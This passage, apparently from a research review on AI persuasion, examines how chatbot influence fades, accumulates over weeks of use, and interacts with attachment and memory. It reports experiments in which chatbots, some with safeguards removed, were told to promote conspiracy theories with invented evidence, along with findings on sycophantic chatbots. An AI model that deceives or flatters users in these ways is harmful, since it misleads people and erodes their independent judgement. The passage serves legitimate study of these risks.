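Chen and colleagues found that the effects of talking to a chatbot and watching a three-minute film faded at the same rate. In the expert study, the AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the human persuaders at the follow-up, when the humans' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. This doesn't show that AI persuasion fades more slowly, because the AI could have retained anywhere from about 3% to 26% of its initial effect, and the humans anything up to 26% of theirs (95% confidence intervals).

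Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, though they had a reason to expect it would. The AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to argue back, and opinions that people form without much thought tend to be less stable.

Participants in the charity experiment also received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 points to 1.4, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0. At most about a third of the original lead could have survived. But this was a new decision, and people who gave generously the first time may have felt that they had done their share.

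Results from shorter follow-ups vary widely. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made participants feel warmer towards them, but most of that effect had faded within a week.

By contrast, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found no fading after 14 days in a trial with 400 people. The dialogue aimed to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. At follow-up, the effect was 102% of its initial size, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the effect could have shrunk or grown by about half.

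*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a numerically larger shift two weeks after the chat than immediately after it. The comparison included only about 45 people, and the result was only just significant after the researchers removed two outliers, so it is weak evidence that effects can grow.

Beliefs in conspiracy theories may return more slowly. The original DebunkBot experiment followed participants for two months, and Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, describe the reductions in belief as durable. They ran their own experiments days after the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. A chatbot lowered participants' belief in their own theory about the event by about 7 points.

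In the follow-ups to those experiments, researchers asked about new events, so they measured whether the effect spread rather than whether it lasted. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. Participants who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of saying that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second incident. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a deadly attack on a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation made no detectable difference to beliefs about that attack, although participants who had talked to the chatbot scored 3.3 points lower on a general measure of conspiracy belief. A debunking conversation may therefore make people a little more sceptical of the next conspiracy theory, but these results don't establish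 that it does.

### Why one half-life doesn't fit

For Chen and colleagues' chatbot, the formula gives a half-life of 5 × ln 2 ÷ ln(0.363/0.206), or about six weeks. For the AI in the expert study, it gives 43.5 × ln 2 ÷ ln(12.9/1.9), or about sixteen weeks, since ten months is about 43.5 weeks.

Chance could explain part of the gap between the two half-lives. If we treat the immediate effects as exact and use only the confidence intervals at follow-up, the first half-life could be from 4 to 12 weeks and the second from 9 to 22.

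The Levers study is a better comparison for the expert study, because many of the same researchers ran both on the same platform in the same country, with similar tasks. About 39% of its effect remained after a month, which implies a half-life of roughly three weeks. If the AI's 12.9-point effect had kept halving every three weeks, less than a hundredth of a point would have remained after ten months. The measured effect was still 1.9 points, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.4.

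One explanation is that an effect has a part that fades quickly and a part that lasts:

R(t) = L + (1 − L) × 2^(−t/h)

Here L is the share of the effect that lasts and h is the half-life of the rest. If L is 14% and h is two and a half weeks, about 40% of the effect would remain after one month and 14% after ten months, close to what the two studies found. The part that fades quickly might come from arguments people still have fresh in their minds, and the lasting part from a fact they remember or a position they have come to see as their own. But a formula with two adjustable numbers will fit almost any two follow-ups, so the match is not evidence for this explanation.

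The studies also differed in ways that could affect retention:

- Chen and colleagues' chatbot built rapport and talked about immigration, while the expert study's AI argued from facts on ten issues that the debaters had chosen.
- The expert study used several newer models, and the Levers follow-up figures are for GPT-4o.
- People in the expert study held about four conversations each on average. Most were on different issues, but some people discussed the same issue in more than one study, so their results don't come from a single exposure.
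- The ten months is a median. Some people answered after only five, when more of the effect may have remained.

The half-lives are therefore only a rough guide. A trial could measure the shape of the decay by randomly assigning each participant one follow-up date, such as a week, a month, three months or ten months after the conversation. Surveying each person only once would avoid reminding them of the issue along the way.

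The shape of the decay curve matters for estimating harm, because the harm depends on how much of the effect remains when people act. Under the two-part formula, the effect of a conversation three months before an election would fall to about a sixth of its original size by polling day, so a campaign would do far better to wait until the last week.

### Who comes back

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but some people never answer the follow-up. About 66% of participants returned in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, about 69% in the expert study and 84% in the experiment with Democrats. If people's reaction to the chatbot influences whether they return, the follow-up can overstate or understate how much the effect faded.

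Suppose a chatbot moves 50 people by 20 points and another 50 not at all, for an average of 10, and that nobody's opinion changes afterwards. If all the unmoved people return for the follow-up but only half of the others do, the average will be 25 × 20 ÷ 75, or 6.7 points, and a third of the effect will seem to have disappeared. If everyone who was moved returns but only half of the unmoved people do, the effect will seem to have grown to 13.3 points.

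Hackenburg and colleagues removed much of this error by comparing the same people at both dates. The 12.9 points in the table is the immediate effect in the conversations they later asked about again. The comparison still covers only people willing to answer another survey, who may have found the conversation more memorable than those who ignored the invitation.

Researchers can also give extra weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely return, as they would with an unrepresentative sample. If a third of the people similar to a participant return, her answers count three times. Costello and colleagues did this after the Trump experiment and still found the debunking effect. After the Kirk experiment, they found some evidence that people's chances of returning depended on which conversation they had been given and what they believed afterwards. Weighting can't correct for reasons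 for not returning that nobody recorded, such as annoyance with the chatbot.

Another method calculates bounds by assuming that the missing people would have given extreme answers. In the expert study, the AI's lead over humans remained under both weighting and bounding, and return rates were similar for the AI and human groups. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up as a whole, meaning they had not published a plan for it in advance.

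When a follow-up has too few people to detect a difference between groups, some researchers use a "persistence analysis", which Costello and colleagues took from Lin and colleagues. It predicts a person's belief at follow-up from their beliefs just before and just after the conversation:

belief at follow-up = a + b × belief before + c × belief after

The coefficient c is meant to measure how much of an immediate change lasts. If two people start with the same belief but one ends the session 10 points lower than the other, that person should be 10c points lower at follow-up. The coefficient picks up change from any source, so it is not a treatment effect, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge. It would also be distorted by anything that influences the answers at the end of the session and at follow-up but not the first answer.

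Noise in the answers can also make an effect seem to persist. Suppose nobody's belief ever changes, but people use the slider inconsistently, so any two of their answers correlate at 0.8. The answer after the conversation then helps predict the answer at follow-up because it is a second measurement of the same belief. In this case c is 0.44, which looks like 44% persistence of a change that never happened. A difference between randomly assigned groups at follow-up is much better evidence of persistence.

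### What lasting effects reveal about demand

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by careless answering or by demand, where participants tell researchers what they think they want to hear. For demand to produce the ten-month result, people would have to remember which side their conversation partner had taken on each issue and still want to please the researchers.

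This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared. Those could have been real persuasion that faded, insincere answers given out of politeness, or both. If 4 of the original 12.9 points came from politeness, the AI really persuaded people by 8.9 points, and 21% of that effect lasted. Polite answers in the first measurement make the immediate effect look too large and make real persuasion seem to fade faster than it does.

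The argument is also much weaker for follow-ups after 7 or 14 days. People may well remember a conversation that recent and try to give consistent answers, so these follow-ups can't rule out demand effects in the same way.

### Harmful beliefs and the duty to correct them

All this evidence comes from persuasion that researchers were willing to leave in place for weeks or months, such as arguments about a policy or against a conspiracy theory. When a study gives people false and harmful beliefs, the researchers have to correct those beliefs before the participants leave. Akbulut and colleagues did this with a compulsory quiz about the invented funds and supplements. An effective debriefing makes it harder to learn how long the beliefs would have lasted.

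*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, that had this limit. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot that argued for or against it. The researchers allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. In the first experiment, they used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and conversations took about five minutes.

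Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, while arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief nearly as much when promoting conspiracies, by 11.9 points.

Everyone who had talked to a promoting chatbot then read that it had probably given them false information. Next they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first chatbot's secret instructions and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With the ordinary GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started.

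These beliefs were therefore easy to reverse within minutes, under conditions that a real victim would rarely have. Someone whom a chatbot has misled at home usually isn't told that it lied, and has no second chatbot with access to exactly what the first one said. Participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers expected, since they had just been told that they were deceived. Because there was no later survey, we don't know whether the correction lasted.

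We also can't assume that these effects fade at the rate measured in the political studies. Belief in an invented story might fade faster than a policy opinion if friends or news reports contradict the story. It might also last longer, because believers in a conspiracy theory can dismiss contrary evidence as part of the cover-up and may seek out similar claims. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because participants received a correction, so we can't see how their beliefs would have changed without it.

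The study was better suited to testing how to prevent the harm. When the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, promoting the theory raised belief in it by just 4.6 points, while debunking it worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the promoting conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all. In the rest, it could still mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

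The fourth experiment compared newer models, with their normal safeguards in place. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

Researchers could learn more about how quickly effects fade without leaving anyone with a dangerous belief. They could use harmless falsehoods, such as an invented story about how a street got its name, and delay the correction by a week for a randomly chosen half of the participants. All participants would agree beforehand to receive some false information. Researchers could also survey people a month after a normal debriefing to see whether they still accepted the correction. Neither design would show how long someone keeps believing a chatbot that has told them to stop taking their medicine.

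## Trials in which people use a chatbot for weeks

A regular user often starts a new conversation before the effect of the last one has faded. Suppose each weekly session moves a belief by an amount d, and a share r of the influence built up so far survives from one week to the next. Straight after session n, the total influence is:

d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹ = d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

As the number of weeks n grows, rⁿ approaches zero and the total effect levels off at d ÷ (1 − r), where d is the effect of one session and r is the share of an effect that remains a week later. By then, each session only replaces what faded during the week. Follow-ups to single conversations gave rough half-lives of six and sixteen weeks, or r of about 0.89 and 0.957. At those rates, the total would level off at about 9 or 23 times the effect of one session.

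The total effect of repeated sessions takes one half-life to get halfway to its ceiling, so a short trial can't distinguish the shorter half-life from the longer one. After four weekly sessions, the total would be 3.4 times the effect of one session with the shorter half-life and 3.7 times with the longer one. If part of each session's effect never fades, the total has no ceiling, because the permanent parts keep adding up.

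The formula can't hold indefinitely, though. If one session moves someone by 5 points, 23 times that is 115 points, on a scale that only has 100. The formula assumes that the fiftieth session works as well as the first and that influence always fades at the same rate. Several things could change that:

- Saturation: a chatbot that has used its best arguments for a rent cap has less to add next week, and the user may already be near the top of the scale.
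- Boredom: the user skims the replies or stops opening the app.
- Suspicion: the user notices that the chatbot always pushes the same way and starts to discount what it writes.
- Competing sources: friends, news reports and rival chatbots argue the other way between sessions, which lowers r.
- Trust: the user comes to rely on the chatbot, so later sessions have more effect than earlier ones.

Small changes in how much each session adds can make a large difference to the total influence. If each session added 20% less than the one before, the total could never exceed five times the first session's effect, even if nothing faded. If each added 5% more, the total would keep growing.

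### What the trials measured

None of the trials below ran the obvious test, which would be to have a chatbot push people towards a particular belief for weeks and measure that belief as it changes. They mostly measured well-being, reliance on the chatbot and preference for AI over other people, so they can't be used to estimate d or r for a belief. They do show whether some reactions to a chatbot get stronger with use.

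*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. They analysed data from 981 people. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same trial to study whom people wanted to confide in.

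Two other trials included a group without a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,400 Americans and gave some of them a sycophantic chatbot, instructed to agree with users and support their views. Others got a neutral chatbot, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about dilemmas such as whether to end a friendship. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days.

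*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, covers a similar period but only a single conversation per person. The researchers had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and asked them two to three weeks later whether they had followed its advice.

| Trial | Grew over time | Changed, with no evidence of steady growth | No detectable effect |
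|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | None shown | Slightly less loneliness and slightly less socialising, with no AI-free group for comparison | Not testable without such a group |
| Shi and colleagues, same trial | Unknown, since they compared only the start and the end | Share preferring AI for personal issues, up from 25.4% to 31.9% | The same preference among people assigned non-personal topics |
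| Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic against neutral | Feeling understood by the AI | Inclination to ask AI for advice, intention to act on its advice, lower satisfaction with social life | Time spent with others, intellectual humility, feeling understood by people |
| Guingrich and Graziano | None lasting | Wish for company, higher on days 7 and 14 but not on day 21 | Loneliness, social health, effect on relationships |
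| Luettgau and colleagues | Only one conversation | Share who said they followed the advice: 75.6%, against 59.5% of controls | Well-being at follow-up |

### Growing rapport without growing influence

Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed people after every conversation, so their trial gives the clearest view of change over time. Participants felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, but this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. This happened even though the researchers wiped the chat history after each session.

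None of the other measures taken after each session increased. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more inclined to act on its advice than people who used the neutral one, but this inclination didn't strengthen as they felt better understood. This is some evidence against the idea that trust makes each session more influential than the last, at least over three weeks with a chatbot that has no memory.

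The sycophantic chatbot also narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to ask AI for personal advice and how inclined they were to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral chatbot, on a seven-point scale. This shift appeared early and then persisted, although the paper's abstract describes it as happening over three weeks of use. If the effect of each session had added to the last, the gap should have kept narrowing.

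Shi and colleagues found a larger change in the ChatGPT trial. Among people assigned to personal topics, the share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (people could choose both). Much of that change could have come in the first few days. In two other experiments by the same team, people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger. The size of that gap isn't comparable with the change over the month, because these participants answered immediately and the only human option was a stranger. But it shows that a preference can change substantially after a single session.

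These preferences could affect how often people are exposed to a chatbot's influence. Someone who takes every quarrel to a chatbot will have more sessions with it, and perhaps fewer conversations with people who would disagree. Three weeks was too short to show a drop in those conversations, if one occurs. The sycophantic chatbot made people slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent about as much time with others.

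### Following advice

Luettgau and colleagues came closest to measuring influence on behaviour. Three quarters of people who discussed their health, career or relationships said weeks later that they had followed the chatbot's advice. The rate was above 60% even for advice that an automated judge rated as high-stakes. But nearly 60% of the control group, who had talked about hobbies, also said they had followed advice. Some participants may have reported things they were going to do anyway, or said yes because they thought the researchers expected it. The 16-point difference between the groups is therefore a better measure of the effect of discussing a personal problem than the 75% figure.

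Following a chatbot's advice isn't a sign of manipulation. The researchers filtered out harmful replies, and a review found that only 0.09% of the model's messages had potentially contained harmful advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly. So people seem to judge the reasons they are given, though that is less reassuring if a chatbot can give good-sounding reasons for bad advice.

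More experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. This could be because trust grows with use, or because people who already trust chatbots use them more.

### How much the null results rule out

Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between people who used Replika and people who played word games. But only 155 people finished the trial. A trial with about 78 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations and will usually miss anything much smaller.

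*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a much more precise null result from a month-long trial. An AI built to seek a relationship with users had an estimated effect of zero on emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. Unlike the other trials, this one also had a comparison group that talked to an AI only once, at the start of the month.

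Even a precise null result on well-being is weak evidence about manipulation, because a person whom a chatbot has talked into a bad investment may feel fine until they lose the money.

Earlier trials suggest that people's liking for a chatbot can rise or fall over weeks of use. Guingrich and Graziano describe one by Croes and Antheunis, in which 118 people had seven short chats with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, over three weeks. Over time, they liked it less and told it less about themselves. In a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, people encouraged to use newer chatbots socially and emotionally became more attached to them, though not more dependent. The two trials differ in the chatbot, the instructions and the amount of use, so we can't tell which difference explains the opposite results.

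### When users choose their own dose

The most widely repeated finding from the ChatGPT trial is that heavier users ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the topic and the type of chatbot, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Fang and colleagues describe the link as a correlation. It can't show that heavier use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

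Suppose the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. During the trial, half the participants have a bad month, perhaps after a break-up. Their loneliness rises by 0.4 points, and they chat for 10 minutes a day to fill the evenings. The others' loneliness doesn't change, and they chat for 4 minutes a day. Each extra daily minute will then be associated with about 0.07 points more loneliness (0.4 ÷ 6). Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, doesn't remove this bias, because the bad month came after that first measurement.

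The bias can even make a helpful chatbot look harmful. Suppose each daily minute of use lowers loneliness by 0.02 points. The people having a bad month would then end up 0.2 points lonelier than they began, and the others 0.08 points less lonely. Heavier users would still look worse off, by about 0.05 points per daily minute.

Self-selection can also hide harm. If people who feel a chatbot is bad for them use it less, the remaining heavy users will be those who tolerate it best. The correlation in the ChatGPT trial could therefore be too high or too low.

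Adjusting for time spent causes a further problem when the assigned chatbot affects how long people talk. People with the more expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so six minutes is ordinary for a voice user, but a text user who spends that long is keener than most. The trial's main analysis compares voice and text users with equal minutes, so it compares different kinds of people and loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

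Researchers could avoid these problems by randomly assigning the number of minutes or sessions, but half an hour of required chatting may affect people differently from half an hour they wanted. They could instead offer a randomly chosen half of the participants a bonus for using the chatbot more, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. That would show the effect of extra use on the people who used the chatbot more because of the bonus.

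### Paying people to keep going

One of the main reasons a chatbot's influence might stop accumulating is that people get bored and stop using it. Paid trials make this less likely by giving them a reason to continue. Guingrich and Graziano offered weekly bonuses and warned people that they might have to leave the study if they used Replika on fewer than four days a week. Participants complied on an average of 6.6 days. Four weeks after the payments ended, 22% of those who answered a follow-up had used Replika again, compared with 62% who had gone back to the word games.

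The trial therefore mostly measured the effect of a companion app on people who didn't want one. The 14 who kept using it are more like real users, but they are too few to analyse. Participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, so that trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

Whether people wanted to talk to an AI also affects how they respond to it. In their five-minute experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would prefer an AI or a human, then assigned a partner at random. People rated the AI above the human stranger for empathy and enjoyment only if they had said they preferred an AI. An automated judge rated the AI's replies equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference seems to come from how people received them. Trials that assign a chatbot to everybody may therefore understate how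 strongly willing users respond. This doesn't apply to every outcome, because talking to the AI made people more likely to choose one next time, whatever their original preference.

Dropout also removes evidence about boredom. The researchers analysed 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the ChatGPT trial. They excluded 644 for missing daily tasks and another 101 for using the chatbot too little. These exclusions make sense for studying the effect of regular use, but they leave out the people who lost interest.

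The exclusions may also have made the groups less comparable. Before the trial, 31.6% of the people analysed in the personal-topics group preferred AI for personal issues, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group, which could explain the gap. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the initial preference, but other differences may remain.

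Fewer people dropped out of Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. In the chatbot groups, 84.3% of participants completed all 12 sessions, and dropout didn't differ significantly between conditions. This makes their comparison of sycophantic and neutral chatbots more trustworthy.

### A chatbot that changes during the trial

Companies update their chatbots without consulting researchers. If an app becomes friendlier in the second week of a trial and users feel closer to it in the third, the update, rather than repeated use, could be the cause. With a control group, researchers can tell whether the app had an effect by the end of the trial, but not why the effect changed along the way.

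Ibrahim and colleagues kept the model from changing during their trial by using a single version of GPT-4o, whereas Guingrich and Graziano used the public Replika app. A fixed version makes the effect of repeated exposure easier to measure, but it is less like real use, where the product changes and may remember more about the user each week. Researchers could separate the effects of repeated exposure and product updates by keeping one group on the fixed version and giving another group the updates.

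To test whether effects accumulate, a trial could use a harmless topic on which people have weak opinions, such as whether a town should plant limes or oaks. Researchers would randomly assign people to 1, 4 or 12 weekly conversations with a fixed model that argues for one side, timed so that everyone has their last conversation in the same week. For 12 sessions, the formula predicts 6.9 times the effect of one session if the half-life is six weeks, and 9.5 times if it is sixteen. A ratio near 3 would suggest saturation, boredom or suspicion. A ratio above 12 would mean that later conversations had more effect than the first, because 12 equally effective sessions could have at most 12 times the effect of one, even if nothing faded.

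## Relationship, trust and memory

In a one-session study, the chatbot is a stranger. Someone who has used the same chatbot for months may be attached to it, may have good reasons to trust its advice, and has probably told it a lot about themselves. Each of these could make the person easier to influence, or harder:

| What builds up | How it could raise influence | How it could lower influence |
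|---|---|---|
| Attachment | The user comes back more often and doesn't want to fall out with the chatbot | The novelty wears off, or the chatbot keeps the user happy by agreeing with everything |
| A record of good advice | The user stops checking | The user has seen its mistakes and knows where it is weak |
| Stored knowledge | The chatbot can use the arguments and the timing that suit this user | Wrong details put the user off, or the chatbot repeats the user's own opinions back |

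### Attachment to a warm chatbot

The most detailed evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, the trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues that found no effect on emotional health. The researchers varied how much a model engaged in relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, and showing a personal interest in the user.

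They did this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers train to represent one trait and then add to the activations:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ controls how warm the steered model is. The researchers used five values from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), and at zero the model, Llama 3.1 70B, behaved as usual. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can get a model to abandon them. When the researchers simulated such attempts, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

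The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults to chat with an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use an AI with or without a memory of earlier chats. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session. The table compares the warm versions of the AI with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

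| Measure | Warm minus cold (points) | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | No significant change in the gap |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, and faster with warmer versions |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, and faster with warmer versions |
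| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

Participants found the warm versions less engaging as the weeks passed, but they became sadder about the conversations ending. Most of that increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access, so it may be a reaction to the ending rather than a steady growth in attachment.

Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5), and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at λ = 0.28, which is fairly close to the peak.

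The study classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting rose while their liking for the AI fell. This definition is loose, since even a tiny rise combined with a tiny fall counts. Warm versions of the AI produced about one more case per 23 people than cold versions. Warm versions that discussed personal matters produced one more case per 11 people than cold versions that discussed policy.

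The published results don't show whether attachment made people easier to persuade. Kirk and colleagues collected data on this but are keeping the results for a separate paper. Each week, participants discussed a moral dilemma with the AI and talked about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. In the policy conversations, the AI argued for one side.

Short experiments give little reason to expect a large effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies that varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality in conversations about charity. The changes affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), making a chatbot warmer didn't significantly raise trust. Emotional trust and trust in the chatbot's competence predicted persuasion in opposite directions. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that being fond of a chatbot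 and thinking it competent influence people in separate ways. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test real attachment.

There is better evidence that attachment affects whom people turn to. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, feeling understood accounted for an estimated 59% of the sycophantic chatbot's effect on whom people wanted to ask for advice, while increased certainty did not explain it. Attachment could therefore increase a person's exposure to a chatbot even if it doesn't make any single conversation more persuasive.

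### Recreating a companion in the laboratory

If researchers could recreate a long relationship with a new chatbot, they could study its effects without access to companies' data. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, tested this with people who already used the companion apps Replika or Character.ai. 303 users rated their own companion on 22 measures. Then 110 of them began weekly chats with "Study Bot", a plain GPT-4.1 chatbot that could draw on their earlier sessions. They rated it on the same measures each week for four weeks.

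The table shows how much higher people rated their own companion on seven-point scales. "Relationship intensity" includes statements such as "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me". The last row gives the number of measures that differed significantly in either direction.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Depth of personal disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
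| Relationship intensity | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Distress if they had to stop | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Measures that differed, out of 22 | 8 | 18 | 16 | 9 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that views of Study Bot became more like views of people's own companions from the third week, but their data support a weaker claim. Most of this change only reversed a drop in the second week, and the two differed on about as many measures in the fourth week as in the first. Only 84 people were left by the fourth week, and the researchers say that those less engaged with the bot were more likely to leave, which would raise the later ratings.

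People had only just met Study Bot, so a relationship with it can't explain the similarity in the first week. Hwang and colleagues attribute the similarity to carry-over, because people's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of the new bot. Alternatively, some people may rate every chatbot highly. Either way, researchers may be able to reproduce part of what companion users bring to a conversation by recruiting companion users, even for a single session.

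But the study didn't reproduce the closeness. After a month, people still disclosed less to Study Bot, found it easier to replace and expected to miss it less. If attachment makes people easier to influence, these differences matter most, and an experiment with a new chatbot would probably understate the effect. This study didn't measure influence either.

### What a chatbot knows about its user

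Several one-session experiments have tested whether giving a model personal details about participants makes it more persuasive, and the gains are mostly small. In the Levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues, information about the participant never added more than a point. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which simulated users' responses predicted that a personalised chatbot would lead people to behave in more environmentally friendly ways. Real people who used it showed no significant change compared with those who used an impersonal one.

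*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests but doesn't establish that GPT-4 was more persuasive when it had personal information about the people it debated. With that information, people who debated GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. Without it, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. Because both comparisons are with human opponents, finding a significant lead in only one of them doesn't show that GPT-4 did better with the information than without it.

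These experiments gave the models very little information about their readers. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes one in which the model had at most seven demographic and three political facts about each reader. Ten yes-or-no facts can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 types of people. The UK has over 50 million adults, so each type would include about 50,000 people on average. People of the same type share an age group and a party but differ in circumstances the model couldn't see, such as an urgent debt or an estranged brother.

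Months of conversation can reveal which arguments a person has accepted before, as well as things they wouldn't tell a stranger. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants who discussed personal matters were more comfortable sharing private thoughts than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth.

Knowing more about a user doesn't guarantee more influence, though. In the memory condition of that trial, another model summarised each conversation and the chatbot received the summaries. Participants rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 without the summaries. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how engaging or helpful they found the AI and little effect on attachment, although it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend. Even without memory, people thought the warm versions were more personalised than the cold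 ones, so a chatbot can seem to know someone without storing anything about them.

By the end of the month, the summaries covered at most three and a half hours of conversation, far less than a heavy user's history. The published results also do not show whether memory made the AI more persuasive.

Memory can also make a chatbot less persuasive if what it remembers is wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one. A chatbot that remembers a user's late husband as alive would probably be less persuasive than one with no memory.

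Stored knowledge also changes how the model behaves. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that this context often made the models more likely to agree with the user. Profiles summarising the user had the largest effect, with a 45% increase in agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added context didn't come from a real user, so part of the effect doesn't depend on knowing the person.

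*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with simply giving the model the old conversations. The memory systems made models more sycophantic, and the step that extracts facts to store was an important cause. One possible reason is that a stored note such as "believes vaccines are unsafe" leaves out the doubts the user expressed at the time. *PersistBench* (2026) identifies three ways stored memories lead to sycophancy: the model repeats the user's beliefs, flatters their view of themselves, or defers to expertise they have claimed. The benchmark deliberately combined strongly biased memories with factual questions, so its results don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

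The findings on personalisation and sycophancy are compatible because the studies measured different things. The personalisation experiments measured how far a model moved people towards a position it had been instructed to promote. The sycophancy tests measured what models write, without checking whether anyone's beliefs changed. A chatbot that agrees with its user is unlikely to change their mind, but it may prevent a change that would otherwise have happened. Suppose someone who rates a belief at 70 would have dropped to 60 after talking to friends, but stays at 70 because a chatbot keeps agreeing with them. The chatbot has had a 10-point effect, but a study that measured only movement towards a new position would miss it.

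### An adviser that has been right for months

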